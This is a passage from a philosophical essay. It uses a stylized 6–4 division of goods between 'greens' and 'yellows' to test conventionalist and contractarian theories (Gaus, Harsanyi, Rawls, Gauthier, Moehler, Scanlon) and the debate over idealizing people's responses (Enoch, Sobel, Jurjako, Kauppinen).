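H and I might accept this if they thought the toss had been fair, because they would have had the same chance as A and B of getting the rule they wanted. The history of a real custom may be less fair, because group size and bargaining power can tilt the result, as O'Connor found. If yellows are few or poor, the process that produced the 6–4 convention was more like tossing a loaded coin. Gaus's argument applies equally to both cases, because it depends only on whether the resulting rule is eligible.

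### Which absence of a rule the yellows should imagine

The second round of deletions can't remove the 6–4 convention. That round removes a rule only if everyone prefers some alternative, and because the split wastes nothing, no other division is better for both groups. If we assume for now that the members care only about how many units they get, whether the convention survives depends on whether a yellow would do better with no rule.

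That depends on what people would do without a custom. They might ask for 4, 5 or 6 at random, each a third of the time. A demand of 4 yields 4 as before, a demand of 5 succeeds two times in three and yields an average of about 3.3, and a demand of 6 succeeds one time in three and yields an average of 2. The overall average is about 3.1, so the 4 units that yellows get under the custom would be an improvement.

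But a cautious yellow gets 4 without any rule, which is also why the split may not count as a convention in Hume's sense. If she compares the custom with that 4, the custom isn't eligible either. If greens can also count on 4, a custom of 4–6 fails for the same reason, and equal division is the only one of the three that both groups prefer to having no rule.

Neither comparison is obviously right. Greens who noticed that yellows were playing safe would soon learn to ask for 6, and the society would return to the 6–4 split without anyone having a duty to follow it. This is a real possibility under blameless liberty, which removes people's standing to complain about one another but does not change their habits.

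| What happens without a moral rule | Green gets | Yellow gets | Divisions that both prefer to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes random demands | about 3.1 | about 3.1 | 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 |
| Each group can count on 4 | 4 | 4 | 5–5 |
| The 6–4 habit continues, without blame | 6 | 4 | none |

In the last case, a yellow gets 4 whether or not the custom has moral authority. That authority only adds guilt if she asks for more and blame if she's caught. So she has no reason to endorse the custom as a moral rule, though she may be wise to keep asking for 4. This seems to me the most natural way to understand why there is no moral rule here, because the 6–4 split is an equilibrium and would last even if no one had a conscience. A moral rule against theft is different, since most owners would be worse off if thieves had no conscience.

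Richard Arneson raised the general problem in *Drawing the Baseline* (Cato Unbound, 2011). He was discussing whole political orders, where having no rule means having no government. Many people find that prospect horrifying, and he saw no reason to give it special status in the comparison. Some people are equally horrified by a state that lets the poor go without, and others by one that taxes the rich to help them. A theory that defaults to the minimal state whenever these people disagree favors inaction without justification.

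Gaus's own conclusions show how much the choice of default can matter. According to Lister, Gaus thinks people concerned only with their ability to act and pursue goals would accept a fairly strong right to resources. But Gaus then lets them consult all their values, and those who believe in desert would rather have no such right than help the undeserving. The strong right therefore fails, and only weak duties of assistance might survive. If the default were some guaranteed minimum, the believers in desert would need everyone's consent to remove it. Ganghof (2012) finds a similar difficulty in Gaus's preference for voting rules that require more than a simple majority. He argues that Gaus has to give up equality as the baseline to defend this preference, and that it is then unclear why only fully democratic governments should be acceptable.

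One response is to let everyone decide for themselves what counts as acceptable. Arneson objects that this would give too much weight to the picky. A yellow who finds the 6–4 rule insulting might prefer even the 3.1 units she would get from random demands, and could then veto the rule. But a green who finds equality insulting could veto 5–5 in the same way, which would again leave no acceptable division. Greens and yellows would then be at blameless liberty, and in practice they may well end up with 6–4.

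In *Moral Equilibria* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gaus admitted that he could not say much to help. He suggested thinking of a justified morality as a kind of Nash equilibrium, in which each person of good will, judging by her own values, finds that acting on the shared morality is her best response to others who do so. When a rule falls below someone's baseline, adopting it is no longer her best response. If "best response" refers to behaviour, the 6–4 convention passes easily, but so would handing a purse to a robber. If it refers to taking the rule to heart, we must again ask whether a yellow has reason to do that, which the baseline was meant to settle.

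### How much reversibility has to do

If random demands are the right comparison, 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 are all eligible, and which one prevails can depend on history. The custom that favours greens would then have moral authority over yellows. To prevent such results, Gaus relies on both the rankings and several further requirements, listed by Lister, that any rule proposed by Members of the Public must satisfy.

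The 6–4 convention easily meets most of them. Everyone must be able to know and understand a rule, and Gaus suggests that it should be simple enough to teach to children, as "Greens ask for 6, yellows for 4" is. A rule should help people avoid conflict, and this one prevents failed meetings. A rule also must not threaten anyone's basic good, which includes bodily integrity, basic liberties and control over the resources a person needs to live. The 6–4 convention fails this test if a yellow needs 5 units to feed her family, but passes if 4 is enough for a decent life, however much more the greens have.

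The remaining condition is reversibility, which means that nobody may support a rule only because they know they will be in a privileged position under it. A green who cares only about units must therefore ask whether she could accept the 6–4 rule as a yellow. If she compares it with random demands, she can, since 4 is more than 3.1, so on this reading reversibility does not rule out the 6–4 rule.

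It has more effect if it also forbids her to prefer 6–4 to 5–5 merely because she is green. A yellow who would like 4–6 must likewise set his colour aside. As in the original position, she will then prefer 5–5 only if she dislikes risk or inequality. The 6–4 rule can be deleted only if *everyone* prefers 5–5.

One sincere traditionalist is enough to prevent that. She thinks people should respect established custom, and she would accept 4 units if she were a yellow. She passes the test because Gaus asks people to imagine being in another position while keeping their own values. The supporter of custom who reached a good reflective equilibrium can therefore keep her custom on the list here too, and so can a yellow who has adapted to it.

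Gaus could rule out any division of goods that depends on group membership when the groups don't differ in any relevant way. The 6–4 convention would then fail before Members of the Public ranked anything, which would leave them very little to agree about. Many people would accept this requirement, but it is a principle of equal treatment, so anyone who used hypothetical agreement to justify such principles would have to assume one at the start.

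The filter can still be useful without it. Some customs leave people so badly off that hardly anyone in their place could prefer the custom to having no rule, even after adapting to much of what it imposes. Foot-binding threatens bodily integrity, and slavery takes away nearly every liberty on Gaus's list. The filter is much less reliable for customs like the 6–4 split, which give the losers something but the winners more.

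### Whether the filter favours existing rules

The procedure gives a reformer no grounds for replacing one eligible rule with another. Both passed, so the only reason to prefer one is that it already exists. If the 6–4 custom between greens and yellows is eligible, Gaus's theory supports keeping it even if a yellow wants 5. If they had happened to settle on 5–5, the theory would have supported keeping that custom even if a green wanted 6.

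Gaus ends *The Order of Public Reason* by urging readers to support moral orders that everyone has reason to accept, and not to undermine them by insisting that they meet each person's idea of full justice. Lister finds the advice worthy but thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of the role of critical moral and political philosophy. He points out that criticizing existing rules is itself part of the morality of any society of free and equal people. So when a yellow protests against an acceptable rule, she is doing something her society's morality already allows.

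Lister also asks why a society may settle on a moral rule through its history but not on a voting method. Gaus rejects democratic choice among eligible rules because people disagree about which voting method is best. But they also disagree about which rule is best, and he accepts letting chance and coordination settle that. If a society has come to share a democratic procedure in the same way, it could use that procedure to move from one eligible rule to another. This would help the yellows considerably, at least if they are numerous, because they could campaign for 5–5 and win a vote instead of waiting for enough people to change their habits at once.

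Gaus partly answers the charge of conservatism in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, where he argues that a society should want some of its members to go on favouring rules it has not adopted. Strict rules against sex outside marriage may have served important purposes before there was effective contraception or antibiotics. When medicine and women's economic opportunities changed, societies with a tradition of dissent about these rules could adapt more quickly because people were already defending the alternative. Gaus compares a society in which everyone is devoted to the current best rule to a field planted with a single crop.

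This gives a society a reason to tolerate a yellow who argues for 5–5, and perhaps to be grateful to her later, because circumstances may change. But it doesn't support her own objection, which is that the 6–4 rule is already unfair.

### Why Gaus came to doubt the contract

Gaus grew less confident that any contract could adequately account for the ways people disagree. *Jerry Gaus*, a memorial by his students and colleagues (Barrett, Gjesdal et al.), traces the change. In his early work he stressed reasons that citizens share. He later accepted that people could support the same rule for very different reasons. In *The Order of Public Reason* he turned to social evolution because he no longer expected reasoning or politics to settle which rule to adopt. By the end of his career he thought even this book had assumed too much agreement.

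In the 2018 essay, Gaus identifies four things that every social contract fixes before the parties begin: who they are, what they disagree about, how strongly they want to reconcile, and what happens if they don't. People disagree about all of these. Alf may think living under common rules with Betty is worth a large compromise, while Betty thinks it is worth only a small one. A theorist who admits only people with a strong interest in reconciliation leaves out much of the disagreement the contract was supposed to handle.

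Gaus meant the eligible set to reduce this problem, since it lets each person say which rules she could accept and where her baseline lies. But how much she values reconciliation affects both answers. A yellow who badly wants to live on good terms with greens will accept rules that are more unequal than those accepted by a yellow who doesn't much care what greens think of her. If the custom has taught yellows to be accommodating, their eagerness to agree will make the custom look more acceptable.

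He also came to think that the contract "crumbles under the burdens of great diversity", because the parties could not do the calculations it requires. He breaks a moral outlook down into six parts, including a person's values, the way she sorts the world into categories, and her predictions about what a rule will do. Ten reasonable positions on each part would give a million possible outlooks. To judge a rule, Betty needs to know how well its wording fits her own outlook and also how just a society would be if people with all those other outlooks lived under it, since they will interpret it and react to it in their own ways.

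He instead studied how people might organize themselves. Each person has a set of rules she could accept and looks for others who can share one with her. Nobody decides in advance how much disagreement is too much. Gaus used models in *Self-organizing moral systems* and in his last book to explore when such people converge on a common rule and when they split into groups with different ones. He found that even people with sharply opposed views could often converge, because a rule becomes more attractive as others adopt it. More surprisingly, a more diverse population sometimes coordinated more easily than a less diverse one. He expected everyone to share some basic rules, while others would hold only within smaller networks.

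Splitting up would suit people who can avoid one another. Yellows already divide equally among themselves, and could do so more often if they dealt with greens less. But when a green and a yellow do meet, they still have to divide the same 10 units, and the tendency to follow whatever rule most others follow also leads people to settle on unequal rules. Gaus hoped that inherited feelings about equality would offer some protection. In *The Rise of a Normative Species* (2021), he argues that the egalitarianism of our foraging ancestors survives in impartial norms against bullying and domination, and that these norms can work in large societies of strangers. A green who threatened a yellow would plainly violate them, but one who politely asked for the usual 6 units might not.

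## What contract designs assume about the parties

Gaus let his Members of the Public keep their own values, so he had to leave the final choice among acceptable rules to history. Philosophers who want a contract to yield a single rule have to assume more about the parties, and those assumptions can change the verdict on the 6–4 convention.

Real greens and yellows take no part in the hypothetical agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that such an agreement cannot bind an actual person. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that most contract theorists no longer treat the agreement as a kind of promise. They use it to work out what reasons people already have, which succeeds only if real people share the reasons that led the imaginary parties to agree. A theorist therefore has to defend each assumption about the parties to the greens and yellows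 who would live under the result.

Theorists who follow Hobbes assume that the parties act only on their own interests, because they hope to convince people who doubt that morality deserves any attention. Others build a moral idea, such as equality, into the set-up and ask which rules follow from it.

### An equal chance of being green or yellow

Harsanyi uses a version of the original position, with the parties behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. The parties assume they are equally likely to turn out to be anyone, and choose the rule with the highest average utility. If a unit is worth the same to everybody, the 6–4 convention, equal division and a 10–0 split all average 5, so the parties are indifferent among them.

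The tie disappears once we specify how satisfaction depends on units. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of units, so that each further unit adds a little less, average satisfaction is about 2.22 under 6–4 and 2.24 under 5–5, so equal division wins narrowly. But if satisfaction rises steadily with units and greens get twice as much from each unit as yellows do, the average is 8 under 6–4 and only 7.5 under 5–5. The best split would then give greens everything.

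Harsanyi defended the equal chances as making a self-interested chooser impartial, since she has to care about everyone she might become. Impartiality is already a moral idea, but it does not show that the 6–4 convention is wrong. The parties also have to agree on how to compare a green's satisfaction with a yellow's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen warned that if they can make only some of these comparisons, they may rule out some options without finding a best one.

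### Rawls's cautious parties

Rawls held that the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy. He thought they would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. They would therefore choose 5–5, where nobody gets less than 5. But maximin does not always favour equality. If an unequal custom led people to produce 12 units and divided them 6.5–5.5, Rawls's parties would prefer it to 5–5.

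Rawls defended this caution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by arguing that the parties care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and that some alternatives might leave them in an unacceptable position. Harsanyi replied that a person who really followed maximin could never cross a street, since a car might hit her. His reply has some force here, because if 4 units are enough for a decent life, it is hard to see why the parties should ignore the chance of getting 6. But Rawls meant the rule for a society's main institutions, and his reasons apply better if work, property and family life are all divided in a similar way.

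Rawls had another reason for the veil, which does not depend on attitudes to risk. He rejected letting the parties bargain because "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness". Before he asked what the parties would choose, then, he had already decided that greens should not profit from their power. He was open about this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought the parties' reasoning matters to us because the conditions he imposes on them are "ones that we do in fact accept". A green who does not accept them can agree that Rawls's parties would choose 5–5 and still see no reason to give up her sixth unit.

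### Gauthier's bargainers

Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, tries to derive fair shares without relying on a judgment of that kind. He imagines greedily taking the largest piece of cake and being told that this isn't fair. He refuses to answer that deep down he would rather share, or that reason requires him to count other people's preferences equally with his own, because either answer would put morality into the premises. His parties know who they are and try to get as much as they can of what they actually prefer.

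Such people still have a reason to bargain. Gauthier describes several factories that each save money by releasing waste into the air, although the pollution costs them more in total than a cleaner method would. They could all gain from an agreement, but first they have to settle how to share the gain.

His rule compares how much each party gives up. A party's range runs from what she would get without an agreement to the most she could get if the others ended up no better off than without one. Her concession is the fraction of this range that she gives up. The parties should choose the agreement whose largest concession is as small as possible.

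| Without agreement (green, yellow) | Proposed split | Green's concession | Yellow's concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5–5 | 5/10 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% |
| (0, 0) | 6–4 | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
| (2, 0) | 5–5 | 5/8 = 62.5% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| (2, 0) | 6–4 | 4/8 = 50% | 4/8 = 50% |

If neither group can get anything alone, the rule selects 5–5. If greens can get 2 alone and yellows nothing, a green's range runs from 2 to 10 and a yellow's from 0 to 8, and the rule selects 6–4. The Nash solution, which Gauthier later adopted for a time, agrees with the rule in both cases.

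Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that there will be no agreement unless somebody concedes at least as much as the smallest possible maximum concession. He holds that a policy that is rational for one person is rational for everyone, so if I may refuse to concede that much, everybody may, and we all lose. Nobody needs to concede more, so conceding more would be irrational. The weak step is the claim that everyone should follow the same policy. A green who has only ever met accommodating yellows does best by holding out for 6 even from a baseline of (0, 0), as in the simulations that produced the 6–4 convention. Gauthier excludes this case by treating the bargainers as though they had no past.

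In the 1979 paper, the baseline was whatever people could expect without an agreement, however they came by it. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected this baseline, and also one based on what each side could threaten to do. He added a proviso, adapted from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the wording quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?* (1990), the proviso forbids making other people worse off unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. It does not require anyone to make others better off.

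The verdict on the 6–4 convention now depends on where greens get their 2 units. The table counts only units, not the burden of the forced work.

| How greens get 2 units without an agreement | Baseline under the proviso | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|
| They grow them on their own land | (2, 0) | 6–4 |
| They force yellows to produce them | (0, 0) | 5–5 |
| They seize 2 units that yellows grew for themselves | (0, 2) | 4–6 |

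This improves on Binmore's contract, which accepts any status quo. It gives yellows a complaint against greens who rob them, and draws attention to how greens got their land. But it doesn't help yellows who are poor without having been robbed, because greens who leave them poor have only failed to make them better off.

It is less clear why self-interested people would accept the proviso. Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, entrenched history and unequal technology, but these can last for centuries. Suppose greens rob a yellow, and she refuses to deal with them until they respect the proviso. She gives up the 4 units she would have had, and the green she turns away also loses 4, falling from 6 to 2. Her refusal might change his mind, but he could equally refuse to deal with her until she accepts 6–4. We can't predict who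 will give way just by assuming that both are rational. If we think it obvious that the robber should, we are probably relying on a moral judgment about robbery.

Compliance is also a problem, as Gauthier saw in the case of the factories. Each owner would like the other factories to stop polluting while their own continues. He later proposed that rational people would become disposed to keep fair agreements with others who do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. Gaus thought this changed what "rational" means, and Moehler (2013) largely agrees in *The scope of instrumental morality*.

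### Moehler's rule for people who share no morality

Moehler therefore gives self-interest a smaller role. In his two-level theory, a society's ordinary moral rules govern most of life, and people may support them for moral reasons. A further rule applies only when those rules, along with discussion and arbitration, have failed to settle a dispute serious enough to lead to violence. This rule does not apply while greens and yellows both accept the 6–4 convention. It becomes relevant if yellows reject the convention and the two groups cannot find another principle they share.

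The parties who choose the rule need not care about their opponents. They want to stay alive, and they value long-term peace more than winning any particular dispute. They also do not know which disputes they will face, or whether they will be the stronger side. Moehler considers this uncertainty realistic and therefore free of controversial moral assumptions. That is plausible for people whose fortunes vary. But a green who has been stronger in every dispute with a yellow has good reason to expect to be stronger next time, and hiding this from her partly imposes Rawls's veil of ignorance.

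Moehler argues that the parties would adopt his weak principle of universalization. It lets each side enter negotiations with at least a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and divides the rest according to bargaining power. He reasons that people who cannot meet their basic needs will fight for what they lack, so even the strong should want to secure a minimum for everyone.

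In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) test whether rationality leads to this principle. They examine the fuller version of the argument in Moehler's book *Minimal Morality* (2018), in which two people repeatedly face a conflict and fight unless both adopt the same way of resolving it. Moehler compares his principle with only two alternatives, giving everything to one side and giving everything to the other, and it does well against them. Messina and Wiens add rules that assign fixed shares, such as three-eighths to one side and five-eighths to the other. Any such rule is an equilibrium if it gives each side more than fighting would.

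For greens who can get 2 units by fighting and yellows who can get nothing, the 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 splits all qualify, as do many others. Moehler could exclude fixed shares on the grounds that they ignore bargaining power, since he says that rational people have a fundamental interest in using all the power they have. Messina and Wiens reply that this confuses what people would like with what it is rational for them to do. If yellows will insist on 5–5, a green does better to accept 5 than to fight for 2, however strong she is. Bargaining power can help people settle on one equilibrium if everybody notices it, much as Grand Central Station helps people meet in New York, but it does not make the other equilibria irrational.

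They then ask whether rational people would at least prefer Moehler's principle to the Nash solution. This depends partly on what the principle requires. On their reading, we first give the weaker party enough of the disputed goods to reach the minimum, then divide the rest by the Nash rule, treating the minimum as what she would have without a deal. The minimum therefore helps her twice, first as goods she keeps and then as a higher fallback when the rest is divided. On a simpler reading, we only raise her fallback to the minimum and divide the original 10 units. In both cases below, Yellows get nothing by fighting.

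| Case | Nash solution | Messina and Wiens's reading | Simpler reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens get 2 by fighting; yellows need 1 to live | 6–4 | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 |
| Greens get 7 by fighting; yellows need 2 to live | 8.5–1.5 | 6.5–3.5 | 7.5–2.5 |

In the case with a fallback of 2, the Nash solution already gives yellows far more than they need. They aren't desperate enough to fight, so greens have no reason to offer them more than 4. Messina and Wiens conclude that the extra share comes from a second fundamental interest that Moehler attributes to rational people, which is to have their basic needs secured before negotiations start. Ordinary rational choice theory doesn't require people to have this interest.

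Messina and Wiens prove that, on their reading, a stronger side always prefers fighting to Moehler's principle when the Nash solution leaves the weaker side without enough to live on. The case with a fallback of 7 looks better for Moehler because the Nash solution leaves yellows in that position, but a green would get 7 by fighting and only 6.5 by keeping the peace.

That proof depends on counting the payment twice. On the simpler reading, greens get 7.5, so they would rather accept the principle than face a credible threat of violence. Part of Moehler's argument therefore still holds, but his principle isn't the only rational choice, because an 8–2 split would also keep yellows alive and greens would prefer it.

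Moehler has a possible defence in *Minimal Morality*, where he says that he uses game theory only to aid exposition and that a formal model might leave out some of the moral considerations in his argument. Messina and Wiens answer that their model can reproduce his conclusion and that building it shows what those considerations contribute. They suggest that he could defend the two interests by appealing to respect for people's autonomy, a modest idea of fairness, or evidence about how people actually behave. Any of these might work, but each would rely on more than instrumental rationality.

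Moehler (2020), in *Minimal Morality, Bargaining Power, and Moral Constraint*, a set of replies to four other critics, describes the whole theory as combining Humean, Hobbesian and Kantian moral features. That seems accurate. The description also suits the theory's practical purpose, because a guaranteed minimum could be a sensible way for divided groups to keep the peace even if it isn't uniquely rational.

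### Scanlon's reasonable objections

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The people who judge the principles know their own circumstances, but they also have the moral aim of finding terms that others with the same aim could accept.

A yellow can object to the 6–4 convention because she gets one unit less than under equal division, and a green can object to equal division because she gets one unit less than under the convention. Their losses are equal, so they have to consider what other reasons each can give. The yellow can add that she ends up with less than the green and that colour doesn't justify this. The green can say that she has always counted on getting 6, or that she could get 2 without any help from yellows. Most people would probably find the yellow's objection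 stronger, and if so, the 6–4 convention fails. This answer comes from a judgment about which reasons are good, not from a formula.

Critics have long suspected that this reasoning is circular. If the yellow party can reject a rule because it is unfair, the unfairness has already settled the matter and the contract adds nothing. Scanlon replies that people can object to what a principle would do to them without first deciding whether it is wrong. This defence works well when the losses are very unequal, as when one person would lose a leg and the other would miss a train, but less well for the 6–4 convention, where the losses are equal and we need some view about equality to choose between them.

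### Why thin contracts follow power

The contracts differ most when greens can honestly earn 2 units on their own and yellows can earn nothing.

| Contract | Verdict in this case | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 6–4 and 5–5 tie | A unit being worth more to one group, or worth less the more someone has |
| Rawls | 5–5 | An unequal custom that gave the worse-off group more than 5 |
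| Gauthier | 6–4 | Evidence that greens got the 2 units at yellows' expense |
| Moehler | 6–4 or something more favourable to yellows | How much yellows need to live |
| Scanlon | Probably 5–5 | A good reason for greens to get more |

Designs that assume little about the parties tend to preserve existing differences in power. Gauthier's bargaining rule gives yellows an equal share when the groups are equally strong and a smaller one when greens are stronger, so it protects yellows least when they most need protection. If we also remove his argument about concessions and require only that nobody can gain by acting differently alone, every split that both sides prefer to fighting is stable, including whichever one they already have. The theory then gives no basis for choosing among those splits.

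Designing rules for selfish people still has some merit. Hume recommended designing a government as if every person were a knave, though he knew this was false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a contract built on this assumption should hold up even when people fall short of higher ideals. The worry is that people who can trust one another would find the resulting rules needlessly poor. Greens and yellows who would willingly share equally don't need a settlement that selfish greens could tolerate.

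Thicker assumptions about the parties let a theorist criticise greens who use their power, but she needs a source for the moral view those assumptions contain. Some moral views would not help the yellows. Harsanyi's parties, for example, are thoroughly impartial and still cannot choose between 6–4 and 5–5. A theorist can reliably condemn the custom only if the contract includes a principle of equal treatment like the one that would have strengthened Gaus's filter, extended to cover the power that goes with colour. Someone who already accepts this principle may learn from the contract that it conflicts with a custom she grew up with, but anyone who rejects the principle will reject the contract too.

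The moral content need not be non-natural. Scanlon believes in truths about reasons that do not reduce to natural facts, but others put moral ideas into a contract without doing so. Gauthier moved in this direction. In a review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, Hurley explains that Gauthier gave up the view that an action is rational only if it gets the agent as much as possible. Gauthier came to defend what he called Kantian naturalism, the view that some requirements apply to everyone in a certain kind of society because they are terms on which its members could agree to deal with one another voluntarily. These terms forbid people to make themselves better off by making others worse off, and require them to share the benefits of cooperation fairly. Hurley notes that Gauthier used them to criticise societies in which an elite group of men takes most of the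 benefits.

A conventionalist could defend a moral assumption in the same way, by showing that people actually care about living on terms that others could freely accept. Greens who care about this have a reason to give up the 6–4 convention, even if there are no independent moral truths. A green who would rather have 6 units need not be mistaken about any natural fact, but other greens can still call her unfair and refuse to take her side when a yellow asks for 5.

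## Why idealize at all?

A green who would rather keep her sixth unit than live on fair terms may ask her critics why the opinions of an idealized version of her should count for more than her actual ones. The critics appeal to what she would approve of if she knew the custom's history, what she would judge if she had nothing at stake, or what she would agree to if she did not know her own colour, but she is not in any of these positions.

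David Enoch asked this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), a criticism of response-dependent accounts, on which something is valuable or right because of how certain people would respond to it. A conventionalist who says that a custom binds people because they would endorse it on reflection holds such an account. Enoch believes in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and he thinks the only good reasons for idealizing people's responses presuppose such truths.

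### A watch that sets the time

Someone who wants to know the time may first check that her watch has a charged battery. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a reply to Enoch, sets out what Enoch draws from this example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a response-dependent account, people's responses make something valuable or right. They do not detect a value that was already there.
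2. People's actual responses give implausible results. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. The theorist therefore turns to the responses people would have if they were better informed, calmer or more impartial.
3. This change needs a reason. The natural one is that it makes people's responses more reliable, as a fresh battery makes a watch more reliable.
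4. A reliable watch matches a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading made the time what it is, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve.
5. So a theorist who thinks that responses make things valuable cannot give the natural reason for improving them.
6. It is not enough that improved responses lead to the right verdicts. One could construct many theories that fit those verdicts, and a good theory needs something else in its favour.
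7. Our habit of trusting informed people doesn't help either. Enoch thinks we have it because we believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent values that informed people are better at noticing.
8. Unless the theorist can find another reason, her idealization is ad hoc.

Enoch concedes that one kind of theorist would be better placed to explain why she idealizes. She proposes that we revise our thinking about value, keeping most of our practice but giving up the belief in independent values. Sobel points out that this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because many of the best-known idealizers, including Richard Brandt, David Lewis and Peter Railton, offered their theories as proposals of this kind.

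Enoch's argument leaves everyone else with a dilemma. They have a reason to use people's actual responses, but the results are hopeless, and they have no reason to use the improved responses that would give better results. Conventionalists face much the same problem. The table shows how the verdict on the 6–4 convention depends on whose approval counts. It assumes that each further unit adds a little less to a person's satisfaction.

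| Whose approval counts | Greens | Yellows |
|---|---|---|
| People as they are | approve of 6–4 | mostly approve of 6–4 |
| Informed people thinking of their own interests | prefer 6–4 | prefer 5–5 |
| Informed people who count everyone's satisfaction equally | prefer 5–5 | prefer 5–5 |
| Informed people who value custom above equality | prefer 6–4 | prefer 6–4 |

A conventionalist who consults people as they are will probably approve the custom, along with most others that have lasted. If she wants to condemn it, she has to explain why impartial people have more authority than informed traditionalists. She can't say that impartial people see more clearly how unfair the split was all along, because that is the natural reason again. The replies to Enoch defend different conditions, and a good reason for giving people information may not be a reason for making them impartial.

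### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel's reply concerns subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's desires determine what is good for her. He imagines testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. We could also run the test double-blind so that nobody steers the result. These precautions help establish an independent fact about how each flavour tastes to her, but her liking still determines which one is her favourite.

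Information matters in the same way when people choose between possible lives. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression wants it as she imagines it, and may not want it as it is. If desires determine what is good for us, we already have a reason to prefer informed ones. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to appeal to the desires of a fully informed person, since it is so hard to know what such a person would want.

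He also disputes Enoch's claim that the motives for subjectivism favour actual responses over improved ones. Railton, for example, wanted an account of a person's good that was not "intolerably alienating", and Enoch takes this to require a link with the person as she is now. Enoch grants that if the motives were neutral, better verdicts would be a good enough reason to idealize.

Sobel answers that people need not feel alienated when they learn they would love butter pecan ice cream if they tried it. Visitors ask locals about restaurants without worrying that the answers will give them alien desires. Bernard Williams described someone who wants a gin and tonic and unknowingly picks up a glass of petrol. On Sobel's reading of Enoch, a subjectivist would by default have to respect even this person's desire to drink what is in the glass, and few people attracted to subjectivism wanted that.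 Dorsey argues that subjectivism by its nature requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

Sobel's case for information seems sound, because a subjectivist who gave more weight to desires based on mistakes would have much more to explain. A critic can still ask why accuracy should matter in a desire, which, unlike a belief, is not meant to describe the world. Sobel admits that a misinformed person does, in an ordinary sense, want the thing she is wrong about. Enoch replies to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

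Idealizing helps the yellows only up to a point. A yellow who is content with 4 may never have lived under equal division, and if she would prefer it after trying it, the 6–4 convention is bad for her whatever she says now. But it may be hard to establish what she would prefer, because she cannot grow up under one custom and then grow up again under the other. Sobel pointed out in earlier work that, similarly, a person who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

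The larger difficulty is that an informed green still wants 6 units. She can know exactly what a fifth unit would mean to a yellow without caring about it as much as she cares about her own sixth. Sobel defends idealization only for well-being, and Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, sees no prospect of extending this defence to moral value.

### What the comparison with colour supports

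On a response-dependent account of colour, lettuce is green because ordinary people see it as green in normal light. People can still be mistaken about colour, since a white shirt looks red under a red lamp. The account therefore specifies good viewing conditions, but it doesn't assume that colour is independent of viewers, as many people think it is.

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends a similar theory, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would, if rational, be disposed to do it because of that fact. He thinks idealization is justified mainly because it lets us distinguish real reasons from apparent ones. For example, the drinker who wants gin wrongly believes she has a reason to pick up the glass.

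The comparison is meant to support a revision of how we think about reasons, which is the kind of theory Enoch is most sympathetic to. Jurjako also offers a defence that requires no revision, citing surveys suggesting that ordinary people are not clearly committed to objective moral truths. Attila Tanyi objects that such surveys record unconsidered reactions, and Yifan Sun objects that they are best read as neutral. Jurjako replies that newer studies ask for more reflective answers, and that neutrality would be enough for him because Enoch's argument needs ordinary thinking to favour independent values.

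Tanyi thinks the two revisions differ, because we lose little by learning that redness depends on our eyes, but reasons might lose their authority if they depend on our responses. Sun worries that there would then be no point in keeping the idea of a moral reason. Jurjako treats this as a question for research, but he suspects that moral practice would survive because shared rules are so useful. He expects most people, most of the time, to find it reasonable to follow widely shared norms. He may be right, but that will not encourage a yellow who objects to one of those norms.

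The argument also has a gap. A theory must distinguish good conditions from bad ones to allow for mistakes, but many distinctions would do this. For example, if we defined a fair split as one that people would approve of at dawn, they could still be mistaken about fairness at other times.

We judge colour in daylight and with ordinary eyesight largely because most of us share them. If we chose the conditions for judging fairness the same way, the ordinary judge would be someone brought up under the 6–4 convention, and the split would count as fair. Jurjako asks for rational judges instead of ordinary ones, but his idea of rationality is thin. At its most basic, it is close to choosing effective means to one's ends, which a green does when she gets 6 units by asking for them. He also does not expect rationality to lead everyone to the same conclusions.

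### Correcting reactions because they cause trouble

Kauppinen draws on Hume and Adam Smith for a reason that also covers morality. He observes that when people act on their first reactions, they end up with things like poor health, garish wallpaper and broken marriages. They don't want these results themselves, so they learn to discount some reactions and defer to people who are better placed to judge. In his theory, a point of view is ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid such trouble.

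Different problems call for different corrections. People who want to protect their long-term interests need information and foresight, and people who want more pleasure from art need practice and an open mind. People also quarrel because each judges from their own position, which Hume said leads to "perpetual contradictions" in society and conversation. Kauppinen's tentative remedy is to judge as an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator would. This explains how a pop star can be admirable for her clothes but not for the way she treats her assistants.

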